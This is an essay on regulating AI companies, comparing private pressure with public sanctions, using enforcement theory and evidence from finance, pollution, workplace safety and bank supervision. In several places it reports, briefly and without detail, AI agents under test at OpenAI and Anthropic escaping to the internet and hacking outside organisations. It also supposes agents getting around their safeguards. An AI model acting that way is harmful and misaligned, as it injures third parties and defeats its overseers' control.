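# Private pressure and public sanctions in the oversight of AI companies

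## Private pressure, public sanctions and who oversees AI companies

Oversight of AI companies, the firms that build AI models or use them in products, works by two broad methods. An overseer can apply private pressure by demanding a change in conduct without telling the public, backed by an open or implied threat. It can also impose a public sanction, which is a published penalty or order such as a fine, a lawsuit or removal from the market. Bank examiners, pollution inspectors and prosecutors have relied on both methods for decades, and most of the evidence on how each works comes from their work.

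Suppose a regulator learns that a company's chatbot has given several hundred people dangerous medical advice. It can call the company, have the fault repaired within days and say nothing publicly. The people who took the advice may then never hear of the fault, and other companies with the same fault have no reason to check for it. If the regulator announces a case instead, the public finds out, but the company's lawyers control every answer it gives, and a dispute over blame may delay the repair. The regulator faces the same choice when it knows only that a company's safeguards are weak and nobody has yet been harmed. In that case, publicity can also help attackers find the weakness.

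The European Commission faced such a choice in early December 2026. Over the summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that might open that month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

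### From a conversation to a recall

The mildest measure is a conversation. In May 2026 Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and to request access to it for the EU. Outsiders know of the plan only because unnamed people familiar with it talked to reporters, as in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Commission could not yet compel anything, but IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports a remark by its spokesperson Thomas Regnier that once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed to.

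The next step is the request for information, a written demand for documents or answers. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI models, sent its first ones on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Formally, the office is asking only for answers, not for changes in conduct. But a company that must describe its safeguards in writing to an office that can fine it has a reason to improve them before it replies.

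In interviews for *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), regulators who police deceptive website design said they usually begin with a private letter that identifies the fault, tells the company to fix it, and explains how to comply. They fine the company only if the fault persists, though they can skip the letter in severe cases. Some authorities will not suggest a particular remedy because they fear endorsing one that turns out to break the law.

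An agreed plan takes that risk. Under this arrangement, called negotiated compliance, the overseer and the company agree on what the company will do and by when, and the overseer holds a penalty in reserve. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) discusses an example in which a plant cuts its sulfur emissions through a new production technique, and in return the agency overlooks the rule that requires a scrubber.

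All of this can happen without the public knowing, whereas a published settlement makes the agreement public. One kind is the deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges against a company but drop them later if it keeps the agreed terms. An order goes further because it does not need the company's consent. US bank regulators, who do much of their work in confidence, have had to publish their legally binding orders since 1989. A fine adds a financial penalty, which EU law caps for developers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

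The harshest step is withdrawal from the market. Regnier told reporters in September 2026 that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it was new for the Commission to raise a recall in public in connection with actual incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that authorities can in some circumstances also ask outside firms to cut off the programming interfaces through which customers reach an AI system.

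The ladder ranks these measures by formality, which is only loosely related to how much they hurt a developer. A private request to hold back a model for three months can cost the developer more than a fine it can pay from a week's revenue.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, an American law professor and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed the standard theory of this ladder of sanctions, which they drew as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the wide base, where inspectors try to persuade. If persuasion fails, the agency can move up to a warning letter, civil penalties, prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. It escalates only when the firm refuses to comply, and it comes back down when the firm reforms. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes this as arguably the most influential model of regulatory enforcement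 in recent years.

The case for starting with mild measures comes partly from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Some managers kept to costly standards even when they risked almost nothing by breaking them, because it was the law or because they cared about the residents. Others thought mainly of money, and many alternated between the two. Punishing first insults conscientious managers and teaches them to resist, but never punishing encourages the others to cheat. Punishment is also expensive, and Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. They cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with US price controls in the Second World War that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey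 as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

John Scholz, whose work the book builds on, reached the same advice without assuming any goodwill at all. He imagined a contest over sulfur pollution in which an agency can be flexible or strict and a firm can comply in good faith or evade. The yearly results look like this:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
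| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In any single year, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict. If neither cooperates, they end up with 75 tons and $3 million, which is worse for both than the 100 tons and $2 million they would get by cooperating.

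The calculation changes when the firm and the agency meet repeatedly. If the agency plays tit for tat, it starts out flexible, turns strict the year after an evasion, and relents once the firm complies again. A firm that evades now saves $1 million this year and pays $1 million extra in every later year that the dispute lasts. If the firm gives next year a weight of *d* relative to this one, cooperation pays when *d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, which means *d* is at least one half. Since *d* also reflects the chance of another encounter, a company that expects to face the same regulator for years has much more reason to comply than one that is about to leave the market or expects the regulator to lose its powers.

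The middle steps matter because an agency whose only real power is a drastic one, such as taking a television station off the air, can rarely use it. The public would accept it only for the worst offences, and firms know this. Recalling an AI model that thousands of businesses depend on may be a sanction of that kind. Where an agency has nothing to escalate to, a company also gains by stalling, since every month of negotiation delays the cost of compliance. In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with "the full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines, according to Uuk's (2026) summary of their letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

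Britain effectively wrote the pyramid into law in 2008. How well the pyramid works is less clear. Braithwaite and a colleague sorted 96 Australian agencies by enforcement style and found a cluster that had enormous powers but rarely used them. That fits the theory, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than the others. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite cites later studies as evidence that the approach is effective, though he is not a neutral judge of it. Agencies have also found it difficult to escalate gradually. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what such theories offer a regulator that manages its staff too inflexibly to adjust its inspections.

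### Secret investigations, secret terms, secret reasons

The pyramid ranks measures by how coercive they are. It does not show when the public finds out, which is a separate matter. An overseer can keep secret the investigation, the terms of the outcome, or the reasons for it, and any of these can be secret while the others are public.

The EU's requests show how an investigation can become partly public. In August 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests but would not name them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she disclosed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic at a summit in Dublin. The AI Office had judged that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU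 AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Outsiders therefore knew who was under scrutiny and roughly why, but the companies' answers to the Commission were not made public.

A settlement published after private talks is another kind of mixed case. Outsiders may not have known about the investigation, but they can now read what the company has promised. The published reasons may be only a few paragraphs agreed by lawyers on both sides, leaving readers to guess how bad the conduct was and what the regulator gave up. Conversely, a regulator may publish a bulletin about a weakness it has found without naming the company. When an app store removes an app without explanation, the public can see the outcome but not the reasons.

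News of an investigation lets customers protect themselves early, but it can also damage a company that did nothing wrong. Published terms let outsiders check whether a company keeps its word. Other companies can learn from published reasons what the law requires of them, which is important under a law as new as the EU's AI Act. In early December 2026, developers of general-purpose models still had no decision under the Act to learn from.

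### Who oversees whom

An "AI company" can be a developer, which builds AI models, or a deployer, which uses a model in a product or service, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with a licensed model. A developer that sells its own chatbot is both. EU law calls the developer a "provider". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models apply to providers and not to deployers of high-risk systems. Other authorities oversee deployers. From December 2027, some deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it, and send the results to a national market surveillance authority.

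A developer can retrain a model, which can also change the products that rely on it, while a deployer can change or switch off only its own product. If a regulator settles a fault privately with the developer, deployers who built on the model may keep selling the faulty version without knowing it.

Both public bodies and private firms oversee AI companies. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the AI Office and national authorities are responsible for almost all enforcement of the AI Act. Data protection and consumer agencies apply older laws to AI. Prosecutors can bring charges, and in the United States, state attorneys general can sue. Government safety institutes test models and give advice, mostly without any power to punish. Private firms also provide some oversight, since app stores control distribution and model suppliers can cut off a deployer's access.

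### Four tests and three comparisons

Four tests can be used to compare private pressure with public sanctions. The simplest is whether the company behaves differently afterwards, and whether other companies do too.

The next issue is the flow of information, both to overseers and to everyone else. Braithwaite found that workplace inspectors heard a great deal when they were friendly and little when they came as tough enforcers. But staff talked partly because they feared being punished themselves, so friendliness alone would not have been enough. This is pressing for AI because the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves, a complaint made in the November open letter.

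Resistance to capture and overreach covers two opposite failures. A regulator is captured when its decisions bend toward the interests of the firms it oversees. It overreaches when it uses informal power to obtain what the law would not let it order. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the conditions that foster cooperation, such as repeated dealings between the same inspectors and a small number of firms, also foster capture and corruption. Oversight of the largest AI developers closely fits that description. As a remedy, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a third party, such as a trade union or an environmental group, access to everything the regulator knows, a place in negotiations and the right to sue.

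The last test is public trust. When the AI Office's powers began in August 2026, an official described its aim as "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called Europe's response in the same weeks, after the first hacking incident, "silence". Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes both remarks. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some developers for months. Both accounts can be true, because private talks look much like inaction to outsiders.

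AI enforcement is too new to settle much on any of these tests, so older fields are useful for comparison. Bank supervision comes closest to an experiment on secrecy, because US regulators use both confidential findings and orders they must publish with the same banks. Environmental agencies have long negotiated plans and deadlines with polluters, and inspectors can measure discharges and emissions, so it is easier to tell whether conduct changed. Deferred prosecution agreements begin in closed negotiations and end in a public document. They also involve large companies whose collapse would hurt innocent people, a worry that applies to an AI developer whose model many other businesses use.

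Comparisons with banking and heavy industry have limits. Bank examiners can learn from generations of failed banks, and regulators and polluters can agree on how to measure sulfur emissions, but no regulator has an agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. AI also changes faster than either industry. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, though in their scheme persuasion works best when the regulator can punish.

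## Why companies give way, and what publicity adds

How well persuasion works depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. Let *c* be the cost of the fix the overseer privately asks for, including lost sales. Let *e* be the company's estimate of the chance that the overseer will sanction it if it refuses. Let *F* be the full cost of that sanction, which covers the fine, the lawyers, and the fix itself, because an order would require it anyway. Let *R* be the reputational loss, meaning what the company loses, apart from any fine, when customers, investors or staff learn of the misconduct.

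A company that refuses pays nothing if the overseer drops the matter and *F* + *R* if the overseer goes ahead. On average, refusing costs *e* × (*F* + *R*), so a company that looks only at money gives way when

*c* < *e* × (*F* + *R*)

Suppose the fix costs €10 million, the sanction would cost €20 million and the damage to the company's reputation another €30 million. Refusing then risks €50 million, so the company gives way if it puts the chance of escalation above 10/50, or 20 percent. Now suppose the overseer can impose the same sanction but must keep it secret. Customers never hear of it, so there is no reputational loss, and the company gives way only if it puts the chance above 10/20, or 50 percent.

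So a private demand gets much of its force from the possibility of publication, even if nothing is ever published. In this example, if companies judged the odds correctly, they would always comply with an overseer that would publicly sanction one in four refusals, and the overseer would never have to publish anything.

The odds are hard to judge when the overseer is new. A bank can estimate them from decades of past orders, but in 2026 a developer of general-purpose models had to guess at *e* from officials' statements and the Commission's record in other fields.

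### When a company reports on itself

We have assumed so far that the overseer knows about the fault, but often only the company does. For example, a developer's own tests may show that an agent can get around its safeguards, and the developer must then decide whether to tell anyone. Let *d* be the chance that the overseer would find out anyway, from a whistleblower, an outside researcher or an accident. If the company keeps quiet, it loses *d* × (*F* + *R*) on average, so it reports the fault if it would lose less by reporting.

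If the overseer keeps the report private, reporting costs only the €10 million fix, and the company comes forward when *d* is above 20 percent. If the overseer publishes the report, the company also suffers the €30 million reputational loss. Reporting then costs €40 million, so the company comes forward only when *d* is above 80 percent, and few companies will think they are that likely to be caught.

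The overseer can decide separately whether to publish reports and whether to publish sanctions, which gives four combinations:

| | Company obeys a private demand if it thinks the chance of escalation exceeds | Company reports its own bad finding if it thinks the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports, public sanctions | 20% | 20% |
| Private reports, secret sanctions | 50% | 50% |
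| Public reports, public sanctions | 20% | 80% |
| Public reports, secret sanctions | 50% | No chance is high enough |

Publicity strengthens the overseer's threat but makes companies less willing to report their own faults. On these numbers, the overseer does best by keeping voluntary reports confidential and publishing the sanctions it imposes on companies that hid something. That is hard to sustain, because reports leak and courts and parliaments ask for them. If the company thinks a private report has a one-in-three chance of becoming public, reporting costs it €20 million on average and the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent. A promise of confidentiality also makes it harder to tell people whom the fault has already harmed, and they may need to know about it.

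### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation does not apply to the fifth of firms that, by Bowles's estimate, would obey without any threat. It also treats a refusal as a single event, so it leaves out what a company gains by stalling and how much it cares about future dealings with the same overseer.

Disclosure covers only what a company has already found. Developers choose much of their own testing, and if they had to publish every bad result, the easiest response might be to run fewer tests. A rule that rewards reporting does little about a company that avoids finding out, so either the law has to prescribe the tests or someone else has to run them.

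If refusing a demand would cost a company more than obeying it, the company obeys, even where a court might have thrown the demand out as unlawful. Small demands are especially likely to succeed, since hardly any company will risk €50 million to avoid spending €1 million.

The most important point for the evidence on publicity is that *e* and *R* vary. Officials have their careers and political superiors in mind when they decide whether to escalate. Reputational loss depends on whom the company harmed and who is paying attention. Research on share prices, regulators' effort and the conduct of neighbouring firms helps to estimate these quantities.

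### What a published penalty costs

Measuring a reputational loss is difficult because news of a scandal usually comes out in pieces: a rumour, an investigation, a charge, a settlement, then lawsuits by investors. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied a setting where the news came out all at once. Between 2001 and early 2011, the UK's Financial Services Authority investigated in private and normally made a single announcement at the end, stating the fine and any compensation. Investors in Britain also rarely brought class actions, so traders did not have to guess at later payouts.

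The researchers began with 341 enforcement announcements by the authority and the London Stock Exchange. They dropped cases against individuals and unlisted companies, and cases where word had leaked early or other news about the company could have affected its share price, which left 40. For each one, they compared the share price over the three days around the announcement with the price predicted from the whole market's movement. They subtracted the fine and compensation from the unexplained fall and treated the remainder as the reputational loss.

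Share prices fell by an average of 1.68 percent. Fines and compensation came to 0.27 percent of the companies' value, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. That is roughly nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. The size of the fine did not predict the size of the reputational loss. With 40 cases the estimates are imprecise (the 1.68 percent fall is about twice its standard error), though the pattern held with many of the discarded cases added back.

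The average reputational loss differed sharply depending on who was harmed. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products, the loss was 2.31 percent. In the other 14, the harm fell on people who did not trade with the company, as when a bank neglected its checks against money laundering. Share prices did not fall in those cases, even though the average fine was higher.

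Where customers or investors were the victims, the reputational loss was more than seven times what the company had to pay. At that ratio, a €20 million sanction brings a reputational loss of about €150 million, and the company gives way to a €10 million demand if it thinks the chance of escalation is above 6 percent. Where outsiders were the victims, *R* is zero and the threshold is 50 percent, the same as if the sanction were secret. In a column for VoxEU, the three researchers concluded that regulators should set much higher penalties for harm to third parties.

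That conclusion matters for AI companies because their products can injure people who never used them. A chatbot that gives its own users bad medical advice does the kind of harm that markets punished. The agents that hacked Hugging Face during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic harmed an outsider. Business customers might still leave after such an incident if they think the product is unsafe for them too. But the British data give little support for relying on bad publicity to punish a developer for harming strangers, so an overseer may need to impose a large fine instead.

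Share prices also measure the judgment of investors, which is only one part of reputation, and they don't exist for companies without listed shares. Some industries face pressure from a particular group, such as a bank's depositors, who may react to a published order.

### Public complaints and private ones

Publicity can also influence the overseer. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment in China that separated this effect from publicity's effect on companies better than most studies can.

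China's environment ministry runs automatic monitors on 24,620 large plants, which produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. The monitors record emissions every hour, and the readings are public. Even so, more than 33 percent of the plants broke a limit at some point in 2019. Enforcement is up to local officials, who must warn a plant and give it a month to improve before they can impose a substantial penalty. Officials told researchers that local politicians pressed them not to let enforcement hurt production. They also knew that a protest over pollution could end their careers.

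From May to December 2020 the researchers' volunteers watched the readings for plants that went over the limit. The researchers had randomly assigned how the volunteers would respond to each plant. For one seventh of the plants, the control group, the volunteers did not complain. For five sevenths they complained privately, by direct message to the local environmental bureau, through a government website or hotline, or by phoning the plant itself. For the last seventh they posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. The private and public complaints had essentially the same wording.

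On an average day, 0.94 percent of the control plants broke a limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24 percent and public ones by about 62 percent. Public complaints also lowered sulfur dioxide concentrations in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7 percent. The effect of private complaints on either measure was too small to distinguish from zero.

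The plants' concern for their image does not seem to explain the gap. Plants that made finished goods presumably had more of a public image to protect, but they did not respond more strongly than plants that made parts or materials. The officials did respond to publicity. For half of the public posts, the researchers hired a promotion company to add about ten likes and shares, when a post would otherwise get fewer than one. Bureaus answered the promoted posts about 40 percent more often, wrote replies twice as long, and were nearly 65 percent more likely to document an inspection of the plant. In the calculation, publicity raised *e*, the chance of escalation, and had little visible effect on *R*.

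The complaints showed officials that somebody cared and, when public, that others could see whether the bureau answered. They contained no new facts about pollution, because officials already had every reading. Some of the private messages threatened to take the matter to higher officials, but the threat made no measurable difference.

Officials might have focused on the plants in the complaints and neglected the rest. To check, the researchers varied the share of plants under treatment from 70 percent in some cities to 95 percent in others. Plants in the control group did no worse in the cities with more complaints. The air in those cities had about 3.5 percent less sulfur dioxide, though this estimate is only weakly significant.

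Two features limit what the experiment can show about private pressure by regulators. The private complaints came from strangers with no power over the plant, so they lacked the threat that makes an official's letter effective. The fix was also cheap. Most large plants already owned the necessary equipment and occasionally switched it off to save energy, and a visit from the bureau could get them to switch it on again. A developer that has to retrain a model or withdraw a profitable feature faces a much larger *c*.

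The lesson for AI oversight concerns the regulator more than the company. When an agency works entirely in private, its critics have little to cite, and officials under pressure to protect a growing industry can neglect a case without anyone noticing. The open letter that urged EU leaders in November 2026 to escalate against developers was a similar public complaint. The European Commission is very different from a Chinese municipal bureau that fears unrest, so the effect may differ in size, but Commission officials are also aware of public scrutiny.

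### Deterring firms that were not caught

General deterrence is the effect that punishing one firm has on the conduct of others. It can matter more than the effect on the punished firm, since a regulator can investigate only a few firms. Suppose ten developers share a weakness that each could repair for €10 million. A public sanction would cost each of them €50 million, but each puts the chance of one at 10 percent. The expected loss is €5 million, so nobody makes the repair. If the regulator then publicly sanctions one developer and the other nine raise their estimates to 25 percent, their expected loss rises to €12.5 million, and all nine make the repair.

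If the regulator had sanctioned that company in secret, the other nine would still believe the chance was 10 percent, however large the fine. Some news would spread through lawyers, trade associations and staff who change jobs. But a company that hears only a rumour that a rival is "in trouble with the regulator" learns little about which of its own practices to fix.

The best test of this comes from workplace safety in the United States. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied press releases by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than one percent of the eight million workplaces under their rules, according to an earlier draft of the paper. From May 2009, OSHA's regional offices were supposed to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties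 of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

The cutoff made a comparison possible, because a workplace with a $39,000 penalty has much the same record as one with a $41,000 penalty but is much less likely to end up in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the rule, so managers could not aim to stay just under it. They could learn of the new risk only by seeing a press release or hearing about one. Johnson therefore looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, where managers were most likely to have seen the news.

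Workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations than those near a firm just below it, compared with an average of 2.3, according to Johnson's online appendix. Regional offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of the release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations, or a fall of 73 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The effect was about half as large across all workplaces within ten kilometres, and smaller still within fifty.

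By comparison, earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by between 28 and 48 percent. Reading about a neighbour seems to have changed managers' conduct more than a visit from an inspector. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. His 2017 draft had put the figure at 40 or more on conservative assumptions, so the exact number matters less than the fact that both estimates are large.

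Two further results help explain why managers reacted. First, they cut violations of rules the nearby firm had not broken by as much as violations of rules it had broken, so they were not simply learning what inspectors were looking for. Second, the effect appeared only where unions were strong, with no improvement where few workplaces had a union or in "right-to-work" states, whose laws weaken unions. Johnson concluded that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers, who could use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

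Publicity therefore depends on an audience with some power over the company. An AI developer's engineers probably have that power because rival firms want to hire them, and large business customers probably have it if they can switch suppliers. People who use a free chatbot, or who were refused a loan by a bank's screening software, have much less. If a deployer mainly harms people like these, a press release on its own may do as little as it did in towns without unions.

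There is weaker evidence that publicity improved the firms OSHA named. Their violations fell in later inspections, but when Johnson excluded inspections triggered by a complaint, referral or accident, the drop was about half as large and not statistically significant. The remaining, routine inspections are the more reliable measure, because publicity may change who complains. The case for publicity rests more firmly on its effect on other firms, and the same pattern appears in research on fines against polluters.

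General deterrence does not always require naming the sanctioned company. Other firms need to know what conduct led to a sanction and how likely one is, and they can learn both from an anonymous notice. But the notice cannot show them what happens to the company's sales, staff or share price afterwards, so it does not change their estimate of *R*.

### Naming a company before the case is proved

The British fines and the American press releases came after officials had found a breach. An overseer can also go public earlier, when it opens an investigation.

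Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tried to move in that direction. Since 2001 its policy, and that of its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, had been to announce investigations only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 the FCA proposed to announce them, and sometimes name the firm, whenever it judged that this would serve the public interest. A parliamentary committee had asked for more openness after looking into the British Steel pension scheme. The FCA's own reasons, which it recounted in *Our Enforcement Guide and greater transparency of our enforcement investigations* (2025), were that consumers could protect themselves sooner, witnesses and whistleblowers might come forward, and other firms could correct the same fault without waiting years for a verdict.

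The plan drew 133 responses, 104 from firms, trade bodies and professional advisers and 12 from consumer and non-profit groups. Consumer groups supported it. The industry objected that the public would treat an investigation as proof of guilt, although about 65 percent of the FCA's cases at the time ended without action. A small firm might lose its funding and collapse before the FCA cleared it. Outsiders could often work out which managers were under suspicion, even if the announcement named only the firm. UK Finance, which represents banks, doubted that most social media users would notice when the regulator closed a case.

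The FCA replied that share prices often did not move when it announced regulatory activity, and that when they did, it was typically because the announcement gave an idea of the cost, such as a large compensation bill. It also argued that faster investigations would leave firms under suspicion for less time. Five recent investigations had ended in under 16 months, compared with an average of 42 months in 2023/24. The FCA's revised proposal that November, *CP24/2, Part 2* (2024), made the likely impact on the firm part of the test.

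This did not persuade the industry. In February 2025 a House of Lords committee found that the FCA had not made a convincing case for its plan to name more regulated firms (UK Parliament, *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way*, 2025). The FCA had told the committee that 56 percent of its investigations ended with no further action. Lord Forsyth warned that half the firms it investigated could have their reputations "unnecessarily and unfairly damaged" (Global Relay, *FCA ‘name and shame’ proposals deemed “an abject failure” amid ongoing criticism*). The FCA dropped the plan in March 2025.

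It kept three smaller changes, which took effect in June 2025. It can now name firms it suspects of operating without authorisation, confirm an investigation that the firm or a public body has already disclosed, and describe an investigation without identifying the firm. By then, 22 of its 40 open investigations into regulated, listed or publicly traded firms were already public, 14 of them because the firm had announced the investigation.

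The FCA's retreat is better evidence of how strong the opposition was than of what early naming does, which the FCA never got to test. Firms whose cases ended in "no further action" were not necessarily innocent, since investigators also drop cases that they cannot prove. Nearly all the objections came from people who stood to lose from early naming. Still, Global Relay's *Game over* reports that the FCA expected to name only two or three more firms a year. The industry fought so hard over so few cases that it seems to take reputational loss very seriously.

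The calculation supports the industry's worry about fairness. If an overseer may announce an investigation whenever it likes, a company that would lose €30 million from the announcement has reason to accept any private demand that costs less, even if the overseer has no case. A company that reports its own fault also risks starting an investigation that the overseer will then announce, and this risk pushes the disclosure threshold back up toward 80 percent.

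Naming a company early can also weaken the overseer's bargaining position. Once the public knows, the company has already suffered much of the reputational loss, so avoiding that loss is no longer a reason to settle. In the example, if the whole €30 million has gone, only the €20 million sanction remains, and the company now settles only if it thinks the chance of that sanction is above 50 percent. A public finding of guilt would usually do some further damage, so the true threshold lies between 20 and 50 percent. The overseer has to weigh this against the benefits of early naming, which can bring witnesses forward and lead customers to stop using a dangerous product in time.

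The European Commission at first disclosed its information requests without saying who had received them, but within weeks Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. An information request is milder than a formal investigation, and the press had already covered the hacking incidents, so her remark probably harmed the two companies much less than an unexpected announcement would have.

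## Bank supervision: confidential findings and public orders

Since 1989 US bank regulators have kept what a bank tells its examiners confidential and made binding orders against the bank public, the combination that did best in that calculation. Before 1989 the orders were secret too, so researchers can compare secret and public orders of the same kind from the same agencies.

### From examination to order

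Three federal agencies supervise U.S. banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks. Together they oversaw 4,336 banks at the end of 2025.

Supervision starts with an examination. Examiners visit a bank every 12 months, or every 18 if it qualifies for a longer cycle. A new rule made nearly 200 more banks eligible for the longer cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. The larger banks have their own teams of supervisors, who watch them all year. Examiners have to work from inside the bank because a published balance sheet shows, for example, how much a bank has lent against commercial property, but not how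 carefully it chose the borrowers.

Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* gives an example of what outsiders miss. Capital rules once treated credit lines of up to a year as risk-free, so banks had to hold capital only against longer ones. Banks responded by offering lines that ran for just under a year. They obeyed the rule but carried more risk than its drafters intended, and two supervisors at the New York Fed reported the practice.

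After the examination, examiners give the bank a confidential rating. They score its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, and add an overall score. A bank with a low rating pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. A bank needs an overall score of 1 or 2 to share an owner with an investment bank.

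Examiners who find a specific problem can issue a matter requiring attention, a confidential written notice that the bank must act on. The Federal Reserve has a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention. These notices affect the bank's rating, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* explains, so a bank that ignores one can expect a worse rating.

The next step is an informal agreement, in which the bank's board may pass a resolution promising to fix the problems or sign a memorandum of understanding with the regulator. If that fails, the regulator can issue a formal order, which may tell the bank to stop a practice, raise more capital or replace its loan procedures. The regulator must publish the order and, later, the notice that lifts it. A bank that violates an order risks fines or the loss of its deposit insurance, which would soon force it to close. The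 law firm Paul Hastings warns banks that unresolved deficiencies can lead to a "downward spiral" through these stages.

### Where the private steps get their force

Most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, yet banks usually comply. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who earlier led the Fed's supervision as a governor, attributes this to the powers behind supervisors' requests, and his history fits the enforcement pyramid well. Under the National Banking Act of the 1860s, the OCC could do little to a national bank except close it for breaking the statute. It could urge an imprudent bank to change, but it had no legal response to a refusal unless the bank was also breaking the law and the Comptroller was willing to close it.

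Congress later added the middle levels of the pyramid. In 1966 it let regulators order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it added fines. Banks also need their regulator's approval for mergers and new branches. Tarullo observes that banks can be much more diligent about old complaints when a merger is waiting for approval, because delay can make the deal fall through. This pressure works without publicity, since a bank can lose a merger over a problem its customers never hear about.

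### Why the findings are secret

The agencies defend secrecy mainly as a way to keep banks candid. OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026) argues that effective supervision depends on a candid exchange of information, which requires protection from public disclosure. Examiners ask to see doubtful loans and internal arguments about risk, and bankers would put less of this in writing if they expected it to be published. The same fear of publicity can deter a company from reporting its own fault.

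The other worry is a run. Depositors with more than the insured limit can lose money if they are among the last to withdraw, so a rumour is reason enough for them to leave. Even a sound bank has lent out most of its deposits and cannot repay everyone at once. In February 2025 the FDIC stopped publishing the combined assets of the banks on its problem list because of this fear. It had kept the names secret, but a jump in the total could reveal a large bank's identity or cause a run on the wrong bank. Wolf Street's *FDIC ends disclosing total assets of banks on problem bank list* (2025) objected that the agency had published the total from 1990 until late 2024 without harm to financial stability.

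The confidentiality rules bind the bank as well as the regulator. Under the OCC's current rule, a bank needs the agency's approval to disclose a finding, with some exceptions, and the rule suggests that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime. A bank that thinks a demand is unreasonable therefore cannot simply take its complaint to the press.

### Does supervision change what banks do?

Secrecy makes that question hard to study. Most research on broad samples of banks comes from people affiliated with the agencies, because only they can see the ratings.

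*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time. The largest banks in each Fed district get extra attention, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more than a similar bank in a district with many larger banks. The paper matches such banks and finds that the closely watched ones made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

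Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a case where supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its staff did not move with it. The associations it oversaw then took more risks than others, and more of them failed.

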